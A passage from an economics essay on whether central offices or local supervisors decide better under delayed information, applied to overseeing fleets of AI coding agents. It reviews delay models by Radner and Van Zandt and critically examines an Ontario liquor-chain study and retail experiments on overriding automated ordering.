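The formula assumes that supervisors don't know how noisy their own judgement is. If they learn to allow for the noise, they keep 77% of the ideal payoff instead of 70%, and the break-even delay at q = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9 falls from 3.1 days to 2.6. Showing supervisors their error rates therefore weakens the case for a slow centre, even if their estimates don't improve.

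It also assumes that supervisors see conditions at once, and busy people often don't. If supervisors are a day late and their error variance stays at 0.3σ², then at q = 0 and ρ = 0.9 the centre can be 3.2 days late and still do as well as they do. That is 2.2 days behind the supervisors, compared with 1.7 when they see conditions at once.

### When the centre also makes mistakes

A central office with errors of its own has less time to spare. If it makes the same error of variance τc² in both departments, it loses 2(1 + q)τc², and it does better than the supervisors only if

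ρ²ᵈ > (1 − q²)[1 − τ²/σ² + (1 + q)τc²/σ²].

At q = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9, the break-even delay is 3.1 days for a centre that makes no errors. It falls to 2.1 days if the centre's error variance is 0.1σ², and to 1.4 days if it is 0.2σ². At 0.2σ², the centre's error variance is still a third smaller than the supervisors', but it can tolerate less than half the delay that an error-free centre can.

The office might try to reduce its errors by reading every record twice. Suppose the departments don't interact, the first reading takes a day and leaves an error variance of 0.1σ², and a second reading takes another day and halves that variance. In fast-moving departments, with ρ = 0.9, the second reading lowers the payoff per department from 0.71σ² to 0.61σ² because the added delay outweighs the gain in accuracy. In slow-moving departments, with ρ = 0.99, it raises the payoff from 0.88σ² to 0.91σ².

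A centre can also mistakenly treat d-day-old records as current, in which case it earns (2ρᵈ − 1) · 2σ²/(1 − q²). At q = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9, its break-even delay is then 2.6 days. After a week its payoff is negative, so the company would do better to ignore the centre and run the usual number of agents every day. The payoff never falls below zero if the centre discounts old records properly.

### Sudden changes

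Code bases often stay the same for a while and then change all at once, for instance when a release begins. Suppose a department's condition stays the same on 90% of days and takes a new random value on the other 10%. The correlation from one day to the next is still 0.9, so the break-even delay is the same as before.

But in this case, the centre's record after three days has a 73% chance of being exactly right and is otherwise useless. The centre can't tell whether the record is right, so it has to hedge by responding weakly either way.

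Each supervisor could fix this with a very small message telling the centre immediately that something has changed, without saying what. The centre would then respond fully to records that are still valid and ignore the rest. The share of the variation it can predict would rise from ρ²ᵈ to ρᵈ, which is from 53% to 73% after three days. The break-even delay would double, to 6.1 days at q = 0.5. As with management by exception, this works only if the supervisor notices the change.

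### A supply chain with late reports

Chen (1999), in *Decentralized supply chains subject to information delays*, solves a more realistic problem of the same kind. Several divisions of one firm form a supply chain, and each manager knows only their own division's inventory. Goods and information take time to move between divisions. Chen first treats the managers as a team in Marschak and Radner's sense and derives the best ordering rule for each division. These rules depend on the information lead times, which are the times information takes to travel along the chain.

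Longer information lead times increase the safety stock a warehouse needs, even when everyone orders sensibly. Suppose goods take four days to reach a warehouse, and the warehouse's orders take another five days to reach the supplier. The warehouse has to plan for nine days of demand instead of four. If demand is independent from day to day, its standard deviation over nine days is one and a half times as large as over four, so the warehouse needs about 50% more safety stock.

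Chen then considers managers who are each responsible for the costs of one division. The owner can get them to follow the team's rules, with no loss to the system as a whole, by measuring their performance with accounting inventory levels.

The last part of the paper drops the assumption that managers behave rationally. Chen finds that upstream members, who are furthest from customers, then need accurate information about customer demand. A factory that sees only a retailer's orders can't easily tell a real rise in demand from a manager's overreaction.

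The same problem arises if the centre relies on supervisors' reports. Suppose those reports contain the supervisors' errors, with τ² = 0.3σ², and the centre discounts the latest report for both noise and age. At q = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9, the break-even delay falls from 3.1 days to 1.8. The company can restore it to 3.1 days by letting the centre read the agents' own records.

### Why centralising creates delay

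So far the delay has been a fixed number that the centre can't change. Economists first studied the losses such a delay causes, and then where the delay comes from. Marschak and Radner examined how delay in processing information affects the value of decisions in chapter 7 of their 1972 book, according to Cukrowski's *An Economic Analysis of Numerical Data Processing in the Firm* (1995). Cukrowski's own model treats a demand forecast as a service that loses value as the delay grows.

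Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, examined where the delay comes from. He modelled managers as information processors of limited capacity and judged a network of them by the number of processors it needs and the time between receiving information and carrying out the decision. A network is efficient if no one can reduce either without increasing the other.

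In Cukrowski's version, each processor can read one number and add it to a running total in one step. Passing on a total takes no time, but the recipient needs a step to read and add it. With 40 reports and eight processors, each processor first adds up five reports in five steps. The processors then combine the eight totals into four, then two, then one, in three more steps. The whole job takes eight steps, compared with 40 for one processor working alone.

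Adding more processors soon stops saving time. A running total can cover at most one report after the first step. The number it covers can at most double with each later step, when one processor adds in another's total covering equally many reports. A total can therefore cover at most 32 reports after six steps and 64 after seven, so no network can add up 40 reports in fewer than seven steps. In general, n reports need at least 1 + log₂ n steps, rounded up.

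For the company with 300 agents, one reader would need 300 steps, a staff of 32 would need 15, and a staff of 128 would need ten. Adding more people or monitors would not reduce the number below ten. If each step takes 15 minutes, the central office needs at least two and a half hours to get a complete picture.

The same arithmetic gives the delay from centralising alone. Ten department supervisors who each read 30 reports finish in 30 steps. If the same ten people form a central office, they finish in 34, because they must also combine their ten totals. The four extra steps are a short delay if each takes a minute, but a long one if each requires a meeting.

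### Decisions that need combining

Not every central decision involves this delay. Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, give the example of n firms that each choose the better of two projects. If comparing two projects takes one period, n administrators can make all n choices in one period. If the firms merge and want the best n of all 2n projects, the choice takes more than log₂ n periods, because many comparisons must wait for the results of others.

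Running a fleet requires both kinds of decision. An automated check like the one in Claude Code judges each command separately, so it avoids the delay of combining information. Deciding which 20 of the 300 agents most need human attention means comparing them all, which causes that delay. Applying a central standard involves combining much less information than centrally allocating people or computing time.

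Van Zandt and Radner assume an "iron law of delay", under which only a limited amount of recent data can enter any one decision. If each operation takes one period and combines two pieces of information, a decision can use at most one observation one period old, two no more than two periods old, and four no more than three periods old. Using more recent data about one agent therefore leaves room for less about another. They connect this with Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that people need decentralisation to use local knowledge promptly.

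Their model also includes advantages to centralising. When information about one market helps to predict another, a large organisation can use the same processing for more decisions. If all ten departments use the same underlying model, for example, a new fault in payments is a warning to the other nine. Independent fluctuations also partly cancel when a centre forecasts a total. Under some assumptions these advantages outweigh the delay, and larger organisations keep doing better, because a large organisation can always copy a small one's procedure and use only a little recent data.

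Meagher, Orbay and Van Zandt (2001), in *Hierarchy Size and Environmental Uncertainty*, consider how much data a firm should read when it tracks a single changing quantity. More data gives a more precise picture of how things were when the firm collected it, but the picture is older by the time the firm has finished. In their simplest case, where the firm starts afresh with each sample and takes a new one every period, the average squared error is

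(variance of the noise in one report)/n + (variance of one period's change) · d.

A central office that reads every report can know less about the present than one that reads a sample, because combining more reports takes longer. Suppose the office wants to know how often the model shared by all 300 agents misreads its instructions. Let the noise in one report have 100 times the variance of the change in one period, and let combining n reports take log₂ n periods, rounded up. Reading all 300 reports gives an error of 9.3 times the variance of one period's change, while reading a random sample of 64 gives 7.6. If the variance of the change becomes ten times larger, the best sample has only eight reports.

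They also find that the best size for the administration depends on how stable conditions are and whether managers cost anything. If managers cost nothing, the firm should read more as conditions become more stable. If managers are paid, the staff should be largest when conditions are moderately stable. When little changes, a few people can keep up, and when everything changes quickly, a thorough analysis is out of date before anyone can use it.

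### Decisions at several levels

A real organisation keeps making decisions while new data arrive and old data age. Van Zandt (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing as a Model of Organizations*, points out that such an organisation has no single delay. A central office may act on this morning's alert from payments and last week's report from the mobile-app department at the same time, so the d in the break-even formula is a simplification.

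Organisations can use this by dividing decisions between levels. *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem* (Van Zandt, 1994) compares two ways of sharing out a resource among n units whose conditions follow first-order autoregressions. A central office either allocates the resource directly to every unit or allocates it to divisions, whose offices then share out their parts.

His formulas imply that, with ten divisions of 30 agents, a single central office acts on information 12.2 periods old. If each division has its own office, those offices act on information only 8.9 periods old, because each has fewer reports to combine. But the centre's information is then 16.2 periods old, because it has to wait for the divisions. Adding the division offices raises the number of calculations only from 901 to 941.

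If ρ is 0.99 per period, a division office can still predict 84% of the variation in its agents' conditions. The single central office could predict 78%, and the centre above the divisions can predict 72%. With divisions, the company therefore uses newer information for decisions within departments but older information for decisions between them. This is worthwhile if most of the variation is between agents in the same department, but not if the main problem is how to divide testing capacity between payments and mobile.

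Van Zandt's *Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation with Quadratic Costs* presents the full model behind such comparisons, with quadratic payoffs like those in the testing example. Van Zandt's 2002 draft, *Structure and Returns to Scale of Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, uses a reduced form of that model to work out how large a hierarchy should become. An office with s subordinates and information of age L contributes σ²(s − 1)bᴸ, where b measures how slowly conditions change and corresponds to ρ². The age L grows with the logarithm of the number of units below the office. In a large enough hierarchy, the head office's information is so old that its decisions are worth less than its staff's wages.

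The limit on a hierarchy's size is very sensitive to the speed of change. Suppose handling one subordinate costs half of σ² per period. If persistence, ρ, is 0.9 per unit of processing time, the draft's formula rules out any hierarchy of more than 26 units. If ρ is 0.95, the limit is about 860. The best size may be well below the limit, but a modest change in ρ can determine whether one office should cover one department or the whole company.

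When conditions change faster, the best hierarchies are smaller and leave more decisions to lower levels. Faster processing has the opposite effect. AI monitors read much faster than clerks, which favours the centre, but AI agents also change code faster than human programmers did. The value of the centre's information depends only on the ratio of these two speeds, so it stays the same if both double.

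Evidence from ordinary firms in the 1990s did not clearly support the prediction about faster processing. Van Zandt and Radner cite a 1994 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that linked information technology to smaller firms, and a 1998 study by Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt that found firms with more demand for the technology also decentralised more. Technology may have sped up change in the firms' environment even more than it sped up their own information processing, or firms in fast-changing markets may have both bought computers and delegated decisions. The correlations can't distinguish between these explanations.

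### Sharing old information and keeping new information local

The break-even formula assumes a choice between fresh local knowledge and complete but late central knowledge. Control theorists study an arrangement that uses both, called delayed sharing, in which members see their own observations at once and everyone else's after a fixed delay. Hans Witsenhausen worked on the problem in 1971, and Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis returned to it in 2011. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012) treats it as a special case of a more general problem, along with periodic sharing, in which members pool their information at regular intervals. Everyone has the same old observations, so all members can work out the same plan from them. Because recent observations are still private, the plan gives each member a rule for turning private information into an action, rather than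 a fixed action. Dynamic programming, a step-by-step calculation, can find the best rules. Each member's action then depends on both the shared information and what that member has just learned.

The best rule in the testing example is simple. The centre works out its usual allocation from the old records. Each supervisor then compares today's condition with the centre's forecast for their department and adds the difference to the number of agents in the plan. The supervisors can't coordinate these last adjustments, but each can expect the other's to average zero. Without errors, the team earns

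2σ² + ρ²ᵈ · 2σ²q²/(1 − q²),

which is what local supervisors earn alone plus the part of the coordination gain that survives the delay. At q = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9 with a delay of three days, this is 2.35σ².

If the supervisors' adjustments contain errors of variance 0.3σ², the combined rule yields 1.75σ² after three days, compared with 1.40σ² for supervisors alone and 1.42σ² for an error-free centre alone. When the records are very recent, the centre should not let such supervisors adjust its plan, because their adjustments would add more error than new information. At ρ = 0.9, the adjustments help only once the records are more than 1.7 days old, however strongly the departments interact.

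## Field evidence: 634 liquor stores in Ontario

The break-even formula requires numbers from an organisation with both unequal skill and late information at the centre, such as the Liquor Control Board of Ontario (LCBO), the province's liquor chain. Aguirregabiria and Guiton used the LCBO's daily records to simulate headquarters placing the orders instead of the store managers, and they estimate that annual profit would rise by about 2%. They reached this figure by counting every unexplained difference between managers as a mistake, and the figure fits poorly with some of their other numbers.

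### The chain and its records

The LCBO's owner, the provincial government, requires it to maximise profit. The chain sorts its 634 stores into six classes, from AAA for the flagships down to D. The average AAA store took in about $874,000 a week during the study and the average D store about $24,000. (All amounts are in Canadian dollars.)

Each manager decides which products to carry, when to reorder them and how much to order. Deliveries usually take a day. Managers don't set prices. The chain adds a fixed markup to the wholesale price, and every store charges the same for a given bottle. This makes the LCBO convenient to study, because a manager who orders too much can't hide the mistake by cutting the price.

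Headquarters sends each store a suggested order quantity for every product. The stores' data reach headquarters almost immediately, but headquarters takes a week to turn them into forecasts and suggestions. The delay comes from processing information, as in Radner's model, not from slow communication.

Aguirregabiria and Guiton obtained the records through a freedom-of-information request. The records cover 677 days between October 2011 and October 2013, more than 20,000 products and nearly two million combinations of store and product. Estimating the costs behind one combination took about 20 seconds, so all of them would have taken more than a year. They therefore studied five popular products that almost every store carries: a vodka, a rum, a whisky, a white wine and a red wine. The average store sells about 18 bottles of each per week.

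Stores managed these five products very differently. Stores at the 10th percentile kept 11 days of average sales in stock, while those at the 90th percentile kept 33 days. Some stores ordered a given product on fewer than 4% of days, and others ordered it on more than 28%.

### When to reorder and how much

If every order has a fixed cost, such as a delivery truck's visit, ordering a few bottles every day is wasteful. Under fairly general conditions, the most profitable policy is an *(S, s) rule*. The manager waits until stock falls to a lower threshold, s, and then orders enough to raise it to an upper threshold, S.

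Suppose s is 12 bottles and S is 36. A manager with 20 bottles left orders nothing, one with 12 left orders 24, and one with 10 left after a busy Saturday orders 26. The lower threshold protects the store against running out before the next delivery. The gap between the thresholds makes each order large enough to be worth its fixed cost.

The best thresholds depend on expected demand and on costs. Both thresholds should rise before a holiday and fall if storage becomes more expensive. A higher fixed cost of ordering widens the gap between them, so the manager orders less often but more at a time.

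Aguirregabiria and Guiton first estimated these thresholds separately for every store and product. About 98% of stores differed significantly from the average in their lower threshold, and 97% in their upper one. Managers differed most in when they reordered. The lower threshold varied about twice as much between stores as between products in the same store, while the upper threshold varied only about 0.6 times as much. Observable features of the stores, such as size and location, explained less than half of the differences in ordering rules.

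### Inferring costs from orders

The records show what managers ordered but not what they believed about costs. Economists can infer those beliefs by asking which costs would make the orders sensible, a method called revealed preference.

A textbook case shows how this works. If demand is steady and deliveries are instant, the best order size is

Q = √(2KD/h),

where K is the fixed cost of an order, D is daily sales and h is the cost of storing one bottle for a day. Suppose two managers each sell three bottles a day and each order costs $3. The manager who orders 30 bottles at a time is acting as if storage costs 2 cents per bottle per day. The one who orders 60 is acting as if it costs half a cent.

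The model in the study applies the same idea to uncertain demand and four costs: storing a bottle for a day, placing an order of any size, ordering each bottle, and running out. Every morning the manager sees the current stock, the price and the average sales of the last seven days, then chooses the order with the highest expected profit, counting future days as well as today. Random shocks to ordering costs account for orders that the four costs can't explain. For each store and product, Aguirregabiria and Guiton estimated the costs that made the observed orders most likely.

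The profit margin is known, so these costs can be converted to dollars. A bottle of the red wine sold for $11.83, of which the chain kept about $4.90 after paying the wholesaler. A manager who regularly risks losing that $4.90 to keep fewer bottles in the back room must think storage is expensive.

At the median, storing a bottle for a day cost about a third of a cent, placing an order cost $2.97, and each bottle ordered cost a further 3.4 cents. The estimates of the first two costs are precise. Running out cost about two cents beyond the lost sale, but that estimate is very imprecise. For the median product and store, the four costs together came to 1.37% of revenue, which is plausible for a chain whose total expenses, excluding merchandise, were about 16% of sales.

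### The store's part and the manager's part

A manager who behaves as if storage were cheap may be mistaken or may have a large back room. To separate the two, Aguirregabiria and Guiton predicted each cost from the store's class, its number of products, its region, and the population and income of its city. They treated the predicted cost, which they called the store component, as the true one and attributed the rest to the manager's perceptions.

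The predictions explained 53% of the variation in the fixed cost of ordering and 40% of the variation in storage costs, but only 13% for the cost of running out and 6% for the cost per bottle ordered. The study attributes the remaining 94% of the variation in the cost per bottle to managers, but some of it probably reflects real differences between stores. For example, a store with an awkward loading entrance has higher costs whoever runs it, and the regression doesn't include such details. In the first version of the study, from March 2022, Aguirregabiria and Guiton listed sampling error and unobserved differences between stores as possible sources of the unexplained variation. They reduced the sampling error with a correction that pulls imprecise estimates towards the average.

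The method can also miss mistakes that all managers share. If every manager in Ontario exaggerates the harm of an empty shelf, the regression treats that exaggeration as part of the true cost. The manager part averages zero by construction, so it measures only how managers differ from one another. Similarly, a company that evaluates its AI overseers by comparing them with each other can find the unusual ones but will miss a mistake they all make.

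### Education and experience

If the manager part consists of mistakes, it should be smaller for more skilled managers. Aguirregabiria and Guiton searched LinkedIn for the managers and found 143 profiles. They learned the education of 86 managers and how long 136 had worked at the LCBO, and filled in the missing data by statistical imputation.

Education and experience explained less than 1% of the variation in the level of the manager part. This is consistent with the manager part being error, because unskilled managers may overestimate a cost as often as they underestimate it, so their average could be about right. If it is error, skill should reduce the spread (how far managers' perceived costs lie from the predicted ones in either direction).

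The researchers report that the spread depends on education and experience, but their results support this only weakly. Their table compares the spread across classes of store, on the grounds that larger stores tend to have more skilled managers. For storage costs, the spread was smallest in the five AAA stores, as the researchers expected, but among the other classes it fell steadily from AA down to D, contrary to their expectation. Storage costs were also lower in small stores, so the spread may still be larger there as a share of the cost. For the two ordering costs, the spread did not differ significantly between classes.

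It is also unclear whether managers of small stores are less skilled. Those in class C and D stores whose careers the researchers could trace had worked at the LCBO for an average of 25 and 18 years, respectively, compared with 10 to 12 years in the higher classes. However, they had less experience elsewhere in the industry.

Two class B stores in central Ottawa show how hard it is to judge a manager's skill from orders. The stores had similar sales, but one manager had 35 years of experience at the LCBO and the other had one year. The newcomer ordered as if storage cost 34% less and placing an order cost 39% more than the veteran did. Inexperience may explain the difference, but the orders don't show which manager was closer to the true costs.

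### Correcting the managers

The first simulation leaves the decisions with the managers but replaces their perceived costs with the predicted ones. The managers keep their current information, so any change comes from removing the manager-specific part of those costs.

| Average across stores and products | Managers as they are | Without the manager part |
|---|---|---|
| Stock, in days of sales | 26.8 | 22.1 |
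| Stock just before an order, in days of sales | 22.6 | 16.6 |
| Gap between the thresholds, in days of sales | 9.1 | 7.6 |
| Share of days with an order | 17.8% | 16.2% |
| Share of days out of stock | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Inventory costs fall by 12.1% on average. The textbook formula shows how removing errors can change average stock even when the errors average zero. A manager who underestimates storage costs by half orders 41% too much, while one who overestimates them by half orders only 18% too little. On average, the two order about 12% too much, even though their errors in cost cancel out.

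Correcting only one of a manager's errors can raise costs. When Aguirregabiria and Guiton removed only the manager part of the fixed ordering cost, total costs rose by 1.5%. A manager who underestimates the cost of storage will order too much at a time, and one who underestimates the fixed cost of ordering will order too little. If the same manager makes both mistakes, they partly offset each other, so correcting only the second makes the over-ordering worse. A company that retrains an overseer to fix one known bias should therefore check the overall results afterwards.

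One of the study's headline figures, that removing the manager part lengthens the wait between orders by six days, does not match these results. Ordering on 17.8% of days means an order about every 5.6 days, and ordering on 16.2% means one about every 6.2 days, so the wait grows by about half a day. The lower threshold falls by six days, so the researchers may have confused the two. The text also gives the fall in stock as 21%, but going from 26.8 to 22.1 days is a fall of 17.5%.

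The stockout result also needs caution, because real stores in the sample ran out of a given product on about 1% of days, roughly 30 times as often as the simulated ones. The model therefore can't reliably show whether real stores could hold almost five fewer days of stock without running out more often.

### Headquarters places the orders

In the second simulation, headquarters orders for every store. It knows the predicted costs without error, but it uses older sales data. A manager would use average sales over the last seven days, while headquarters uses the average for the seven days before those.

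Average daily profit per store and product is $53.72 when headquarters decides and $52.81 when the managers do. Averaged over all stores and products, delegation lowers profit by 2.0%, or an estimated $34 million a year for the whole chain.

| Effect of delegation, compared with central ordering | Mean | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | −2.0% | −6.1% | −2.1% | +1.8% |
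| Inventory cost | +23.0% | −8.1% | +3.7% | +62.7% |

Delegation raises inventory costs by 23% on average but by only 3.7% at the median, because costs rise enormously in a minority of cases. In at least a quarter of cases, inventory costs are lower under managers than under headquarters. Most of the increase thus comes from relatively few managers, and replacing a typical manager would save little.

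### How reliable is the 2%?

In the March 2022 version of their study, Aguirregabiria and Guiton put the gain from centralising at 0.4%, or $6.8 million a year. They then revised the model, estimated it again on the same records, and found a gain five times as large. The share of store and product combinations for which delegation was better fell from more than a quarter to slightly less than a quarter.

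The dollar figures are also hard to reconcile. The average product in the sample brought in about $50 a day per store, of which the chain's margin was about $20, so a daily figure of $53 cannot be profit in the ordinary sense. The excess may arise because the model's profit figure includes random shocks to ordering costs, and managers order when these shocks are favourable.

The reported gain from centralising, 91 cents a day, is also too large. Storing and ordering a typical product costs 1.37% of revenue, or about 70 cents a day, so headquarters could not save 91 cents even by eliminating that cost. There are also hardly any lost sales to recover, because the simulation has almost no stockouts.

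A rough estimate for the whole chain avoids the doubtful profit figure. The LCBO's stores sold about $5.3 billion a year. If inventory costs were 1.37% of sales, they came to about $73 million, and cutting them by 12.1% would save about $9 million. That is around 0.5% of the chain's annual profit of $1.7 billion, before subtracting losses from delay. This estimate assumes that the five popular products are typical of the other 20,000, and the researchers assumed the same to reach their $34 million. The result suggests that the net gain from centralising is probably well below 2% of profit.

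No journal appears to have published a corrected version. Francis Guiton's author page on RePEc, a public index of economics research, lists three working-paper versions of the study, the latest from 2023.

### The missing price of delay

The study draws a conclusion about two opposing effects but reports only their sum. Aguirregabiria and Guiton call the loss from the one-week delay "non-negligible" and write that it occurs at every store, but they don't give its size. Measuring it would take one more figure, the profit from decisions that use the predicted costs and current information. The difference between that figure and $53.72 would be the loss from the delay. The first simulation comes close to providing this figure, but its published results cover costs and stock, not profit.

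The simulation probably understates the harm from the delay, because it makes only the sales average a week older. In the simulation, headquarters apparently still sees each store's current stock, although its real suggestions rely on the previous week's stock and sales. If it saw stock a week late, it would have to guess how much had sold since. According to the study's demand estimates, a typical product sells 18 bottles a week with a standard deviation of about six, so headquarters would need extra stock to cover that uncertainty.

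The model also reduces recent sales to two levels, high and low, for each product at each store, so a week's delay can mislead headquarters only if the level has changed in the meantime. Managers in the model forecast demand with the same formula as headquarters, using the price, recent sales, weekends and holidays, so a manager who knows about next week's street festival can't use that knowledge in the forecast.

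Even a full accounting might show that the delay does little harm in this chain, because the shelves hold about three weeks of sales. Headquarters can be a week late and still restock a store in time. Some AI fleets have a similar buffer. If code changes wait in a queue before release, a monitor can be a day late and still stop a bad one. For fleets without a buffer, the Ontario result is little guide to how much delay a central overseer can tolerate.

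### If the managers are right

The 2% is an upper bound. Aguirregabiria and Guiton don't calculate the lower bound, which assumes that the manager part consists entirely of real local conditions that headquarters doesn't know about. In that case, centralising would clearly lose money, because managers would be making the best possible decisions with current information, while headquarters would be using the wrong costs and old sales figures.

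The quadratic team model gives an idea of where the answer changes. Let V be the loss the managers would cause if the whole manager part were error, and let θ be the share of its variance that reflects real conditions. The managers then lose (1 − θ)V through their mistakes. Headquarters loses θV by ignoring real conditions, plus an amount D because of the delay. If the real and mistaken parts are unrelated, centralising pays only if

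(1 − 2θ)V > D.

If half of the manager part is real knowledge, headquarters can't do better than the managers even with no delay. If the delay costs half as much as the managers' supposed errors, centralising has no advantage once a quarter of the manager part is real knowledge. The regression explains only 6% of the variation in one of the four costs, so a quarter seems plausible.

The study's assumptions also favor headquarters in other ways. In the study, headquarters knows every store's true costs, which in reality someone would have to estimate, and it needs no extra staff to make its decisions. The chain's records might offer a better test, since headquarters has been suggesting order quantities for years. The study doesn't compare those suggestions with what the managers ordered and what customers then bought, which would show how well headquarters actually judges.

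The chain also occasionally moves managers between stores, so researchers could use its records to check whether unusual ordering habits follow the manager or stay with the store. Aguirregabiria and Guiton estimate one set of costs for each store and product over the whole two years, so their results don't separate the manager's effect from the store's.

### Stores that hardly affect one another

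For reordering at the LCBO, the interaction q is close to zero. How many bottles of vodka a store in Ottawa should order hardly depends on what a store in Toronto orders. Stores can't take customers from each other by cutting prices. They could compete for warehouse stock, but the warehouses appear to have run out of each of the five products on no more than three of the 677 days.

Because the stores have almost nothing to coordinate, headquarters can gain only by making better decisions than the managers, and coordination does little to offset the losses from delayed information. Ontario is therefore a harder test for central control than a fleet of coding agents that change the same files. Deliveries may be an exception, because trucks follow set routes and have limited space. The model holds the cost of that space constant when headquarters takes over, so it leaves out any savings from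 filling trucks better.

LCBO store managers compete with other stores in the chain when they choose which products to carry, because their bonuses depend on their own store's profits. When a store adds a popular wine, some of the buyers may come from another LCBO store nearby. In *Misaligned Objectives and Within-Firm Competition in Retail Chains*, a later paper described by Baggott (2023) for the University of Toronto's economics department, Guiton estimates that this competition costs the LCBO about 16% of its profit, eight times the reported gain from centralising orders.

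The managers in that paper may be highly skilled. The loss arises because they pursue their own stores' interests, so correcting their judgement wouldn't remove it. Guiton proposes giving more authority to district managers, who can weigh one store's gain against its neighbour's loss. District managers are a middle level of control, much like the division offices in Van Zandt's model. They see all the stores that compete with each other and don't have to wait for information from the rest of the province.

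### Authority for the better managers

Aguirregabiria and Guiton propose that skilled managers keep their decision rights and that headquarters order for stores with low-skilled managers. The chain would remove the worst errors and still use current information where managers handle it well. The same mixed arrangement did best in the testing-system example when the supervisors' skill was unequal.

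The study doesn't simulate the proposal, but its results allow a rough estimate. Managers do better than headquarters in slightly under a quarter of store-product combinations. If the chain left exactly those decisions to managers, the gain over full delegation would be at least 15% larger than the gain from having headquarters order everywhere. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because the chain would assign authority by store, not by product, and would sometimes choose the wrong stores.

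Choosing the right stores is difficult because the model measures managers' skill by how closely their apparent costs match the prediction for similar stores. Managers therefore look unskilled if they order unusual amounts for a good reason, and competent if they copy the average. Education and length of service explained too little to be good substitutes for this measure. Before taking authority away from managers with unusual habits, the chain would need to check whether their stores lose more sales or hold more unsold stock than comparable ones.

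## Field evidence: local discretion in other chains and firms

Ontario's order records don't show whether a manager who departs from the usual practice is mistaken or knows something that headquarters doesn't. A company can find out by overruling such departures in randomly chosen stores, letting them stand in others, and comparing the profits.

### Buyers against a stocking tool

A car-parts retailer in the United States tested the judgment of the buyers who choose what its stores carry. Its software forecast demand for each part at each store and flagged weak sellers for removal. The buyers rejected more than half of the software's choices, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). Over 12 months and more than 30,000 products, the retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random.

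*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports that merchants' overrides lowered profitability by 5.77% on average. Overrides raised profitability by more than 23% for parts new to the market, but lowered it for mature and declining parts, which made up the vast majority.

The buyers knew things about new parts that sales records could not contain. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets replacement parts through a dealership, which orders them from the manufacturer. Parts manufacturers therefore learn early which parts are in demand, and buyers learn this from talking with them.

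These buyers work at head office, so the experiment doesn't compare a centre with its stores. The software had more local information than they did, including car registrations and weather near each store. The buyers did better on new parts because they had a source outside the company that the software lacked.

The result also suggests dividing authority by product age, which is easier than dividing it by skill. The Ontario chain would struggle to identify its better managers, but any retailer knows how long a product has been on the market. A retailer could let buyers decide about new products and leave the rest to the software.

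### Changing the forecast instead of the decision

A newer experiment, at a spare-parts chain, had the opposite average result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025), Kesavan, Kushwaha and Dayton Steele found that merchants' changes raised profit by 4.92% compared with automation alone. These merchants changed the demand forecast that an inventory algorithm then used to set stock levels. The car-parts buyers had overridden the software's final decision. That may explain the different results, because someone who knows that demand will rise doesn't necessarily know how much to stock. But neither experiment compared the two arrangements directly.

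In their web appendix, Kesavan and colleagues separate what the merchants knew from the noise they added. Let ε be the error in the algorithm's forecast and η the merchant's change. The error in the changed forecast then has variance

var(ε) + var(η) + 2·cov(ε, η).

A change η to the algorithm's forecast adds its own variance, so it improves the forecast only if its covariance with the algorithm's error is below −½·var(η). The merchants' changes had a variance of 2,361 and a covariance with the error of −2,065, so they lowered the variance of the error by about 1,768.

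The same threshold of one half decides the Ontario case when there is no delay. Suppose each change consists of a correct response to real information plus an unrelated mistake. The size of the covariance then equals the variance of the correct part, so about 87% of the variance in the merchants' changes reflected real information. If that share held for Ontario's store managers, centralising their orders would lose money even without a delay. It may well not hold, because the spare-parts merchants were correcting demand forecasts, whereas the Ontario managers differed in how they perceived costs. The 87% also probably reflects mainly products with large sales.

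The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. The merchants clearly raised profit only for the 30% of products that had earned the most the year before. For products between the 20th and 40th percentiles, their changes lowered profit. Letting them change only the top 30% would have produced a gain about 7% larger than letting them change everything.

The merchants' changes cut the mean squared error of forecasts by 61% for new products and by almost nothing for established ones. The merchants still changed most forecasts for established products, including 82% in the more profitable half and 79% in the less profitable half.

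Results from other companies are also mixed. *Forecast value added in demand planning*, by Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that people's adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of products. Downward adjustments usually helped, especially large ones, while upward adjustments were more likely to reduce accuracy.

### Costs that the software leaves out

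A store manager may also depart from automatic advice because the software ignores a real cost. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues, 2010) examined 19,417 item-store combinations in five supermarkets of one chain. The managers consistently placed orders earlier than the system advised, moving them from busy days to quieter ones.

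The system minimised inventory costs but left out the work of unloading and shelving. Ordering early means storing goods a little longer, but it spreads that work over the week. The managers knew when their staff had time, information the central system lacked. The researchers used the managers' behaviour to design better automatic advice, so the chain could in principle add this knowledge to the system and still order centrally.

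If only some managers in Ontario had this habit, Aguirregabiria and Guiton would have counted it as a misperceived cost. But the supermarket study doesn't show that every change was wise, because it had no experimental comparison and a manager's incentives may differ from the chain's aim of minimising cost.

Other store managers seem to have had weaker reasons for overriding the ordering system. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a talk on another field experiment, describes managers who postponed orders when the system recommended them and rushed to order when it recommended none. A single cost missing from the system's calculations can't easily explain both changes, and the talk attributes such behaviour to bias.

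### Old habits at Zara

At the fashion chain Zara, one manager per country decides how far to cut prices in the end-of-season sales. In 2008 the company tested software that recommends the prices with the highest expected revenue, and clearance revenue in the two pilot countries rose by 5.8%. Zara then gave the software to the other countries but let managers override it.

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, followed these managers through seven sales campaigns. In the first, in winter 2010, the managers accepted the recommended price in 61.0% of cases for stores Zara owned and 46.4% for franchises. When they rejected it, they usually cut prices further. The median recommendation was no new discount, while the median manager's choice was a discount of about 20%. A conflict of interest is unlikely to explain this, because the managers' incentive pay rose with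 the revenue they generated.

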